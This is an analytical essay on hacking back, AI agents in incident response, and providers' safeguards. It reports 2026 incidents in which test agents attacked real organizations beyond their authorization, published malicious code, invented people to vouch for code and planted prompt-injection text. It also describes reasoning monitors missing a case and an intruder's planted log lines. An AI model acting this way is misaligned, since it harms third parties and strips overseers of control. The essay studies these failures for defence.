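This is fairly good evidence that losing servers doesn't deter an organized group for long, but it is weaker evidence about amateurs. Disruption can also be useful without deterring anyone. During a live attack, a responder may need only an hour in which the intruder can't send commands, and a court order will rarely arrive that quickly. This is probably the best argument for hacking back. Usually, though, the responder can get that hour by blocking the attacker's address or disconnecting the infected machines. Hacking back offers more than these steps mainly when the attacker's server holds stolen data that the victim wants to delete, and the attacker may have already copied that data elsewhere.

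The second dispute is about attribution, or working out who is responsible for an attack. Baker argues that attackers make mistakes like everyone else, and that investigators have become much better at identifying who is behind an attack. Governments now name individual hackers in indictments, which supports this point. But an indictment can follow years of work, whereas a company hacking back during an attack has to decide who is responsible within hours.

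Attackers also route their traffic through several computers. Suppose an investigator has to trace an attack through three of them, with an independent 90% chance of being right at each step. The investigator would have a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of following the whole route correctly and a 27% chance of ending up at the wrong machine.

In a 2005 article, Kerr described a worse possibility, which he called a "bankshot" attack. If victims could legally strike back, an attacker who wanted to harm a company could route attacks on other people through that company's computers, then wait for the victims to retaliate against it.

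The attack on Hugging Face shows how easily an honest victim could choose the wrong target. The commands came from a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Forlini reported that OpenAI said its models had broken into accounts on four public services in all. OpenAI didn't identify itself as the source until July 21, eight days after the attack ended. If Hugging Face had destroyed the attacking machine, it would have harmed Modal's customer, and OpenAI's models might have continued from another machine.

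Supporters of hacking back can argue that rules against damage would limit such mistakes. A company that only looks around does little harm on some servers, but on a hospital's server it still sees patients' records. The hospital also has to investigate the intrusion as if it were hostile, because it can't take a stranger's word for what they did there.

Escalation is the most serious danger when the attacker works for a government. A company that disables a foreign intelligence agency's server may think it is defending itself, while the agency sees an American attack. The agency may then retaliate against other companies or the US government. Requiring companies to notify the FBI in advance would reduce this risk by giving officials a chance to object. But it could also increase the risk, since a foreign government could reasonably treat an attack the FBI knew about as one the United States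 had approved.

States already hack each other constantly without going to war, so one company's mistake in hacking back would be unlikely to start a conflict. But the risk grows as more companies hack back, and the US government would struggle to send clear signals to a rival if hundreds of American companies were sending their own.

These arguments leave a reasonable case for protecting the use of simple tracking files and speeding up court orders. The case for letting victims enter or damage other people's machines is much weaker, because victims usually can't be sure whose machines they are, and a mistake harms someone else.

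### Companies and governments in 2026

US policy has nonetheless moved toward a larger role for companies. The Trump administration's cyber strategy, published in March 2026, promises incentives for the private sector to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. A strategy can't change a criminal statute, so a company that responds to those incentives must still get the network owner's permission or a court order for anything the CFAA would otherwise prohibit, or leave that part to a government agency.

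Some members of Congress would go further and revive letters of marque, the commissions that once allowed private ships to attack a country's enemies. The Constitution lets Congress grant these commissions. Representative David Schweikert's Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, introduced in August 2025, would let the president commission private parties to act outside the United States against people and property linked to cybercrime. The commissioned parties would have to post a bond to guarantee their good behavior.

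A commission would solve one problem with hacking back by giving the company public authority for its actions. It would not improve attribution, and the bond would help an innocent owner only if that owner could identify who caused the damage and bring a claim. The risk of escalation would probably increase, because the United States would have formally authorized the attack.

Large companies have meanwhile been doing more to disrupt attackers within the law. In August 2025, Google announced that it was setting up a "disruption unit" to look for legal and ethical ways to take down attackers' operations. In January 2026, it used legal action to take down domains that controlled IPIDEA, a network that let attackers hide behind the internet connections of ordinary people's devices. It also shared what it knew about the network with other companies. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit has worked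 in a similar way for years. These units can work without a right to hack back, but they need lawyers, a lot of data and good relations with the companies that run the internet's infrastructure, and few victims have any of these.

Japan has instead given new powers to the state. Under its active cyber defense laws, passed in May 2025, the police and the Self-Defense Forces can enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. They normally need advance approval from an independent commission. The government has set October 1, 2026 as the date these powers take effect. The laws also let the government analyze certain communications data to detect attacks. Companies that run critical infrastructure must report incidents but get no power to enter other people's servers.

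The Japanese approach handles authority and escalation better than a private right to hack back would, because officials who answer to the government make the decision and can consult diplomats. But officials can still misidentify a server, and a small company may wait a long time before the police or the military consider the attack on it serious enough to act.

### The logs on the outside machine

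In responding to the July attack, Hugging Face took one step outside its own network. The intruding agent had been running commands from a machine the company called an "external launchpad." According to the summary reprinted by Schneier on Security, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from this machine "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion."

Hugging Face used the logs to reconstruct the agent's actions, match them to particular commands, and compare them with records from its own systems. A company that had stayed inside its own network might have understood much less of the attack.

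Modal's *a note on the hugging face agent incident* explains that the machine was running a customer's application. The customer had made the application reachable from the internet without a login and had designed it to compile and run code that anyone submitted. The agent's code ran inside the customer's container, an isolated part of Modal's platform, and Modal says the platform itself was never compromised.

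Hugging Face did not explain in its summary how it retrieved the logs or whether anyone gave permission, and Modal's statement does not mention the retrieval. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists, according to its first disclosure, but this does not establish who, if anyone, agreed to the retrieval.

The legal position depends on how Hugging Face got the logs, and those details are missing. If the customer provided them or let Hugging Face's staff collect them, this was ordinary cooperation between two victims. If Modal supplied them, the main legal issue would be whether Modal had the right to disclose a customer's data. Hugging Face would not have hacked back in either case.

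A retrieval that nobody had approved would be harder to judge. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated authorization under the CFAA largely as a question of whether the gates to a computer, or to an area inside it, are up or down. An application that runs code for any visitor has at least one gate open, but its owner could argue that visitors had permission to run their own code and not to read what other visitors had left behind. The attacking agent used the same opening, so a rule that excused Hugging Face merely because the application was public might also excuse much of what the agent did on that machine.

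This case shows that even a careful account of an incident can leave out the one fact that separates evidence collection from unauthorized access. An AI model asked to help with such a retrieval would need that fact. None of this is evidence that Hugging Face did anything wrong.

### Providers' rules on acting without permission

OpenAI's rules are close to the CFAA on this point. Its cyber abuse policy prohibits dual-use work "without proper authorization" whatever the motive, so a victim who enters a server without permission breaks the policy. Users approved for Daybreak can get answers to more requests, but they still need permission to enter someone else's computer.

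Anthropic's usage policy likewise prohibits accessing systems or exploiting vulnerabilities without the owner's authorization. Neither company makes an exception for a user who is under attack. That is sensible, since a user's claim to be under attack is hard to check and US law doesn't recognize the exception either.

The rules fit less well when someone other than the owner can give permission. A judge can transfer an attacker's domain to Microsoft, and Japan's commission can approve an operation against a server whose owner knows nothing about it. Such orders and approvals can count as the "proper authorization" OpenAI requires, but a rule that accepts only the owner's authorization would, read literally, prohibit a lawful police operation. The difference seldom matters for private responders, because without a court order they can usually get permission only from the owner.

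A provider's rules also apply only to people who use its service. A responder can ask a downloaded open-weight model to help enter an attacker's server without breaking OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms, but the CFAA applies equally, whichever model the responder uses.

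## When the model acts instead of advising

A responder who asks a model for a script to disable forty accounts can read it before running it, and may notice if the list includes the account that runs the nightly backups. An agent, a model connected to tools that let it carry out its own plans, can disable the accounts itself, and the team may not learn of the mistake until the backups stop.

Companies have a good reason to take this risk, because attacks are getting faster. On November 30, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about attack tools built on AI agents. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that CISA, like the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks these tools make attacks faster and more numerous without adding new techniques. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment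 of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA wants faster containment, tighter access controls and advance authorization. A team that reads each of the model's suggestions before acting may be too slow.

### How an agent can make an attack worse

An attacker who wants to stop a hospital from working succeeds if the hospital's own agent disconnects the patient records server. The agent could do this by mistake, because a busy server runs unusual commands and connects to many machines, so it can look infected when it isn't. An attacker who knows how the agent reacts might also leave false signs of infection on important machines. If the agent revokes the credentials of every administrator account, it may lock out the responders and itself.

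A refusal halfway through a task can also do harm. Suppose an agent is disabling forty stolen accounts. After the twentieth, it reads a log excerpt containing attack code, and a safety classifier blocks the request. The intruder now knows that someone has noticed and still has twenty working accounts. At three in the morning, there may be nobody to rephrase the request or take over. Hugging Face's staff saw that hosted models were refusing and switched to another model, but an unattended agent might stop.

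A block before the first step would have done less damage, because the intruder would have had no warning. An agent can therefore check at the start that it has permission for every step, and order the steps so that it can stop safely between them. It can't predict whether evidence it hasn't read yet will trigger a classifier, so the team also needs an alarm that wakes someone up and a record of which accounts are already closed.

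### Permissions, reversible steps and approval

A company can usually let a model give advice about more actions than it lets the model take, because a person can check advice before using it. For example, a model might be allowed to explain how to disconnect any server in the building but to disconnect only three of them itself. The exception is advice that is dangerous in itself, such as a working exploit.

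OpenAI advises security teams to specify which systems and actions they have authorized, and to enforce those limits with permission profiles, which are settings in the software around the model. A profile might let an agent isolate laptops but not servers. An agent with full administrator rights can do as much damage as a thief with an administrator's password. The US military separates the authority to identify an aircraft from the authority to fire on it. A company can similarly let an agent label any machine as compromised but not disconnect it.

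In May 2026, CISA (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents. They told organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains," as TinyFish, an AI company, quotes them. The table applies that principle to common containment steps. The last column is an illustration, and a hospital and a software company would fill it in differently.

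| Step | If it is a mistake | Can the team undo it? | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | One person can't work | Yes, within minutes | The agent, which tells a person at once |
| Block an address at the firewall | A customer or supplier loses access | Yes, if the agent recorded the rule | The agent, with a rule that expires by itself |
| Revoke all administrator credentials | The responders lose access | Slowly | A person |
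| Disconnect a patient records server | Staff lose access to the records | Yes, but not the delays to treatment | A senior person named in advance |
| Wipe an infected machine | Data and evidence are gone | No | A person, after someone has copied the disk |

An agent can act on weaker evidence when a step is reversible. Suppose a person takes 20 minutes to approve a step. If disconnecting a healthy laptop for that long does 1 unit of harm, and leaving an infected one connected does 20, isolating the laptop before getting approval is better whenever the chance of infection is above about 5% (1/21). For a server where a needless 20-minute outage does 100 units of harm and leaving an infection connected still does 20, the agent would have to be more than 83% sure (100/120). These numbers are invented, but they show why one rule for all machines would work poorly. Wiping a machine can nearly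 always wait for a person, because once the machine is off the network, wiping it 20 minutes sooner gains little.

Human approval works only if the person has time to think. Someone who receives two hundred requests in a night will probably start approving them without reading them. It is better to ask rarely, and only about steps that could cause an outage, and to decide beforehand what the agent should do if nobody answers.

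### A separate review before an action runs

A second AI system can handle some of the approvals. OpenAI offers this for its coding agent, Codex, under the name auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that determines which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. According to OpenAI's developer guide, Codex must ask permission to go beyond the sandbox, and the request goes to the user by default. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI lets low-risk actions run freely and stops higher-risk ones for review.

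With auto-review on, a separate reviewer agent approves or denies the action and gives its reasons. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," because turning it on gives Codex no new permissions. After a denial, Codex has instructions to find a materially safer way or to stop and ask the user. OpenAI also ends a run automatically after repeated denials, to make it harder for Codex to get approval by trying again and again.

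OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* says that automatic review is not a guarantee and can make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual conditions, and a live intrusion is both. The page also says that the reviewer only evaluates requests to cross a permission boundary, which is a more serious limit for incident response. If a company has given its agent standing permission to change the firewall, the agent could cut off every customer without review. The company has to put disruptive actions outside the boundary if it wants them reviewed.

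The automatic stop again creates the problem of the half-finished response. Ending a run does little harm when Codex is writing software, but during containment the run should end with a call to a person.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In 2026, several agents under test acted on real systems without authorization. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access open through a misunderstanding. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look.

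The models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognizing that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

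Anthropic first considered these cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. On September 9, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that explanation and disclosed a fourth case, from January. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because the model kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns from points in the same transcript.

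AISI disclosed a similar case on August 4 (*Incident Report*, 2026). Agents were authorized to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had switched off the providers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it didn't think it needed to. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

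Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and nine of the ten runs, out of 43 runs with that model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other run, out of 35. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and this weakens the comparison. AISI also found that a faulty prompt had led some agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. The prompt can't be the whole cause, since agents with correct instructions sometimes acted the same way.

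All of these models had instructions to break into something and ran without their usual safeguards, so the cases are poor evidence of how often a defensive agent would do the same. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, reports that Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the earlier cases. But these incidents are more relevant in one way, because the tasks Anthropic described in detail were ordinary ones such as web searches and data collection, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지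 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most cases, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. A containment agent that lacks a permission it needs will also be unable to finish its task as given.

OpenAI acknowledges that giving approved defenders models with fewer safeguards brings risks from the models' own behavior as well as from misuse.

### Scope in the prompt and scope in the network

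Anthropic and AISI both responded by adding limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic added a classifier that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. It also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, verify this before each evaluation and monitor runs as they happen. In October, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. AISI is building finer network controls and real-time monitoring, and now requires a reason for granting internet access. Its existing monitoring had flagged the behavior on July 28, three days after it began.

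Stating the scope is still worthwhile. Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to phrase limits as instructions rather than descriptions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would have applied in the July cases whether or not the model was online. The description "You do not have internet access" was false, so a model that discovered it was online had to decide what else might be untrue. Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often when Anthropic reran it with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

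Mythos 5 was less responsive and stood down only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Even so, a company can't rely on a written limit that a model might reason its way around.

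A firewall that allows connections only to listed machines works the same way whatever the model believes. It would also stop an incident response agent from hacking back by logging in to an attacker's server that isn't on the list.

Such controls can also be wrong, as the open internet connection in the July cases showed. Nor do they ensure that a permitted action is sensible. A permission profile that lets an agent disable accounts won't stop it from disabling the wrong ones, so the company still needs good instructions and a reviewer.

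Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three cases it had studied in depth. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. Another set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's claim in that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A reviewer of containment steps should therefore check the company's own list of critical machines, not just the agent's explanation of why a server must be taken offline.

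### Text written by the attacker

Much of what an incident response agent reads comes from the intruder, including file names, commands and parts of the logs. An intruder could write in a log that a particular server is safe and needs no further checks. An analyst would wonder who wrote that line, but a model receives both its instructions and the log as text, and may act on the line. Planting instructions like this for an AI system to follow is called prompt injection.

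One of the agents in AISI's tests tried this by leaving malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up and carry them out. This shows that an AI attacker can think of the method without anyone suggesting it, but it doesn't show how often a defending agent would follow such instructions.

An intruder could plant text that misleads an agent into ignoring an infected machine or disconnecting a healthy one. Even if the text didn't mislead the model, it could stall the agent by setting off a safety classifier.

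A company can limit the damage by separating reading from acting. One model reads the raw evidence, has no tools that change anything, and returns only a list of suspect machines and accounts. Ordinary software then checks the list against the agent's permissions and a source the attacker is less likely to control, such as records from network equipment. The attacker's text may still get the wrong laptop listed, but it can't add an action the company never allowed. This separation doesn't help with stalling, so the team also needs a second model or a person on call for that.

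### The US agencies' guidance

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which describes ten voluntary practices for handling agents that do things nobody asked for. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to those who deploy them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing test environments.

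Several of the practices would suit an incident response agent. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, telling it the scope and any rules of engagement, and restricting its network access to an approved list where possible. They advise developers to build ways of stopping an agent quickly and to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. They also recommend drills, which a company could use to find out what state its network is in when someone stops the agent partway through containing an attack.

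The guidance covers fewer defensive-agent failures than its title suggests, so a company that runs such an agent also needs plans for the rest. It defines a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. That would include an agent disconnecting a server it had no permission to touch, but probably not one that follows its rules and still takes an employee offline by disconnecting the wrong laptop. The agencies also treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. An outage that an attacker causes by planting a line of text may therefore count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident instead.

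### Failing the task

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) would require an agent that can't finish a task within its limits to fail it rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft intends the code to guide its models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

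The rule addresses the behavior Anthropic described in October, and AISI's agents would have stopped their attempts if they had followed it. Its drawback during a live attack is that an agent without permission to isolate one last infected machine will leave it connected, even if a workaround exists and the owner would have approved. The company can make such cases rarer by granting the right permissions beforehand, but it can't do much about an agent that treats its limits as optional. An agent willing to get around a restriction for a good reason may also do so for a reason the attacker has supplied.

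The case is harder when an intruder has gained enough control to change the agent's restrictions. An agent that obeys every limit it finds would then obey limits the intruder set. Letting the agent decide which limits are genuine would bring back the problem the rule is meant to solve. It is safer to store the agent's permissions on a system separate from the network it defends, and to have the agent report any unexpected change to a person by a route the intruder doesn't control, such as a phone call.

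## Answers short of refusal, applied to one incident

A model that shouldn't do everything a responder asks can often still do part of it, and during an attack a partial answer now may be more useful than a complete one days later.

### Options between full help and a flat no

The model can ask a question, which works best when the right response depends on a fact missing from the request, such as who owns a server. Questions are better for catching honest mistakes than for catching attackers, who can lie. A responder who replies "it belongs to our supplier" may realize only then that the supplier has to agree.

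The model can also answer the safe part, for example by explaining what a malicious program does without making it work. If that would reveal too much, it can offer general guidance. This may help a manager plan the weekend's work, but it is less useful to an analyst stuck on one encrypted file, who already knows the general approach.

A provider can pass the request to a weaker model, so that an attacker would get less skilled help. Or the model can refer the user to a trusted access program or to a person, such as the company's own decision-maker or the firm that hosts a server. Referring the user is usually the slowest option, but it is the only one that can get them permission they don't already have.

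### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers to some requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to answer or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. The model gave full calculations about igniting a firework compound from a distance when asked in neutral terms, but refused to give the same numbers when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

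In the new training, OpenAI judges the answer instead. It has a model write example answers while consulting the written safety policy, then trains on them. The examples teach three responses: a full answer to a harmless request, high-level guidance when the details are restricted, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives when no part of the request is safe to answer.

In the next stage, the model practices and receives a reward for each answer. The reward is h × s, where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing the task or, if that would be unsafe, by explaining the refusal well and suggesting something useful. With invented scores, the rewards for three answers to a stranger who wants a working exploit might be:

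| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| An explanation of the flaw and how to fix it | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The model therefore learns to explain the flaw. But the same formula could make it too vague when it helps a responder. A full summary of an attack log should score 1.0 for both helpfulness and safety, which would earn the top reward. If the safety grader gave it 0.5 because of the quoted commands, the summary would earn less than a general overview at 0.6, and the model would learn to respond to evidence with generalities. Yuan and colleagues don't report this problem, but their method depends on a grader that can distinguish a log of an attack from an attack.

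OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. A model now has to consider whether its answer would make harm materially easier, not just whether the request looks like a request for instructions. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even when the information is general.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. They collected four answers from every model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had an AI system grade them. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models trained for the test showed a smaller gain on dual-use prompts, but that comparison is better evidence for the method because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

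Human reviewers compared how two matched models, one trained to give safe completions and the other to refuse, answered 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Unsafe answers from safe-completion models also tended to be less harmful. On a set of biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

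The results are less clear for security work. Cybersecurity was part of a broad category of illicit behavior, and the paper gives no separate figures for it. On malicious prompts in that category, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the model it was matched with, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring. On the four-point scale, a flat refusal gets 1 and general safety advice gets 2, so a model can gain a point without advancing the user's task.

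The human reviewers had good records in office work but were not incident responders. An office worker might like advice to preserve evidence and call a professional, but an incident responder, who is that professional, would not. In their study of student defenders, Campbell and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it was too vague to act on, and by that standard some safe completions would be false refusals.

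*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests are refused. A responder whose request is refused would still not get the analysis they need, though the refusal would be more helpful.

### What users learn when the model changes

When Claude Fable 5 launched with its fallback to Opus 4.8, Anthropic said that any of the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions have nothing to do with security, so that average is little help in estimating the rate for an incident responder. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, users doing even routine security tasks "should expect high fallback rates."

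The user sees the notice of the change and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on the older model until the user switches back. Switching back may not work for long, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the message, but a responder who needs the attack commands explained can't remove them. One flagged log could therefore move the rest of an investigation to the older model.

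Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, but only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. Cybersecurity isn't among them, which suggests that mistaken blocks are more common there than in the categories it charges for.

Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 also fall back to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a narrower set of triggers, such as generating exploits and penetration testing. An incident responder might do better to start with Opus 5.5 than with a more capable Fable model that keeps falling back.

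Software that uses the models directly gets different signals. Unless a customer has set up a fallback, Anthropic's API responds to a blocked request with a success code and gives the reason it stopped in a separate field. A program that checks only the code could file an empty analysis as finished. OpenAI's API returns an error named for its cyber policy, which is harder to miss, though for some customers it can arrive partway through an answer.

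Under one restriction in place when Fable 5 launched, users could receive a deliberately weakened answer to some requests about developing advanced AI without knowing it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The day after the release, it promised to make these interventions visible, and it apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

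In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison, Anthropic gave its reason for hiding these safeguards: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." An attacker who sees every block can vary the request and learn where the boundary is. But Anthropic had shown notices for cybersecurity requests from the start, so it evidently thought those safeguards could withstand probing.

Some OpenAI users had a similar surprise in February 2026. OpenAI had said two months earlier that it might send suspicious prompts to less capable models. In a Hacker News post, *Ask HN* (2026), a Codex subscriber describes noticing that the work had slowed down and felt different, then turning on detailed logs and finding that GPT-5.2 was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. A user in an OpenAI forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes what appears to be a company statement that notices of this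 rerouting were still to come. These posts don't show how many people the rerouting affected or whether any of them were handling an attack.

### Why an unannounced downgrade can be worse than a refusal

Suppose an intruder has left backdoors on ten machines. The stronger model would find nine of them and the older model six. If the responder gets a clear refusal, they know that nobody has searched yet and find another way to search. If they see that the older model answered, they know to check again. But if they think the stronger model did the search, they may clean six machines and tell the company it is safe to reconnect while four machines still have backdoors.

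These numbers are invented, and the harm depends on how much worse the older model is at the task. If both models summarize a log equally well, a silent switch does little damage, while a refusal leaves users stuck if they have no alternative. The comparison is a reason to tell the user about the switch, but not a reason to avoid having a weaker model to switch to.

A vague answer can mislead in the same way. If a model replies that the team should monitor the affected systems and follow good practice, the responder can't tell whether the model found nothing or withheld something.

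The block message that Helton received from Claude Code in April was better than this. As Helton quotes it, the message attributed the block to restrictions on cyber content, linked to the application for verified access and suggested an older model. It didn't identify the words that had triggered the block, and doing so would also have helped an attacker. A provider can withhold those words and still tell the user which part of the task remains undone, for example that the model has explained a program but not decrypted the second file.

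### Preparing for a refusal

Defenders can arrange access before an attack, but the approval may not cover what they use during it. OpenAI ties approval for Daybreak Blue to a particular person or service, a workspace or project, a model and a product. Anthropic's Defense Access covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but doesn't list Fable, so an approved responder who opens Fable out of habit probably gets the ordinary safeguards. At the higher Red Team tier, every workspace loses access if the organization exceeds its user limit, so a manager who adds a dozen helpers during an attack could shut everyone out.

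The team can find most of these problems by running an old attack log through the account and model it plans to use, and repeating the test when the model changes. This takes time, and approved access also reduces privacy because both providers normally keep data from approved accounts.

To keep an open-weight model as a backup, the company has to buy or rent hardware that may sit idle for years and have someone who can run the model. It also has to control who uses the model, because no provider is watching for misuse. The model's files should be stored somewhere the defended network can't reach, or ransomware may encrypt them too.

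A downloaded model may not be good enough, especially if it is much smaller than the GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face used. A team can test one by giving it logs from an old incident whose backdoors the team has already found and counting how many it misses.

Manual procedures don't need a model. They include a printed list of phone numbers, the names of people who can approve a shutdown, and instructions for collecting and reading the most important logs. They still work if the company cuts its internet connection to contain an attack, which would also cut off hosted models. They are slower than using a model, and staff have to spend hours practicing them. But every organization needs at least these procedures, because its approved account and its local model could both fail at the same time.

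### One ransomware intrusion, nine requests

In this invented incident, the security lead at a food distributor with 300 employees finds on a Saturday morning that ransomware has encrypted two office servers. The intruder got in through a flaw in the company's remote-access software and copied customer records to an outside server before encrypting anything. The intruder also uses that server to control the malware on the office machines.

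The company has Daybreak Blue and Defense Access. Its incident plan lets the lead isolate office computers and change the firewall, but only the operations director can disconnect the warehouse server, which schedules deliveries. The lead makes nine requests to a model.

| Request | Whose system | Permission | Can the company undo it? | Fitting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the logs | The distributor's | The lead's job includes it | Reading changes nothing | Full help |
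| Explain the captured payload | The distributor's, where the lead found the file | The lead may study it | Reading changes nothing | Explain it, but don't repair or improve it |
| Write a detection rule | The distributor's | The lead has it | Yes, by deleting the rule | Full help |
| Isolate the warehouse server | The distributor's | The operations director must agree | The connection, but not missed deliveries | Ask about approval and prepare the steps |
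| Block the attacker's server at the perimeter | The distributor's firewall | The lead has it | Yes, by removing the block | Full help |
| Test the patched flaw on a copy | An isolated copy of the distributor's server | The lead has it | Yes, by deleting the copy | Help check the patch, and send exploit work to an approved tester |
| Plant a decoy | The distributor's | The lead has it, after legal advice | Yes, but not what an intruder does through it | Ask what the decoy can connect to, then help |
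| Retrieve the stolen data | A dental clinic's hijacked server | None | No | Refuse the login and help contact the clinic |
| Disable the clinic's server | The clinic's | None | Perhaps not | Refuse and suggest who can act |

The log summary should separate what the records show from what the model infers, and list the entries the model couldn't interpret. If the conversation switches to an older model partway through, the lead should note which model produced each finding.

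The lead needs to know what the payload changed, which traces to look for elsewhere, and whether the encrypted files might be recoverable. If the lead then asks why the payload crashes on the test machine, the model can explain what the payload was trying to do when it stopped, without providing the fix that would make it run.

The model can write the detection rule in full and should suggest testing it on last week's logs, since a rule that triggers on every backup would produce too many false alerts for the team to handle. If someone wants to switch off an existing alert, the model should ask about the request before helping, because an intruder would also want the alert off.

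Asking a question makes the most sense for the warehouse server. The model has no information about the incident plan unless someone provides it, so it should ask whether the person responsible for deliveries has agreed. If the operations director isn't answering the phone, the model can suggest something the lead has the authority to do, such as isolating the office computers that connect to the warehouse server.

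Blocking the outside server needs no such check. The lead doesn't yet know who owns it but doesn't need to, because the block only affects traffic to and from the distributor. The model could recommend an expiry date for the rule and a quick check that no supplier uses the same address.

The distributor has since installed a patch for the remote-access software, and the lead wants to know whether it works. The model can compare the version and settings on the copy with the maker's notice and help plan a test, which will often be enough. If only a working exploit could answer the question, the model should say it won't write one and direct the lead to an authorized tester. The company can leave remote access off until the patch has been tested.

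For the decoy, the lead proposes a folder of fake payroll files that raises an alert when opened. The model should ask whether the machine holding the folder can reach other systems, since the intruder might use that machine to attack them. If the lead then wants the fake files to run a program on the intruder's computer, the model should decline that part.

By the afternoon, a public register has shown that the outside server belongs to a dental clinic. The captured payload contains a working password for the server. Logging in to fetch the customer records would be hacking back, since the clinic hasn't agreed to it. The lead might also see patients' records, and nobody could undo that.

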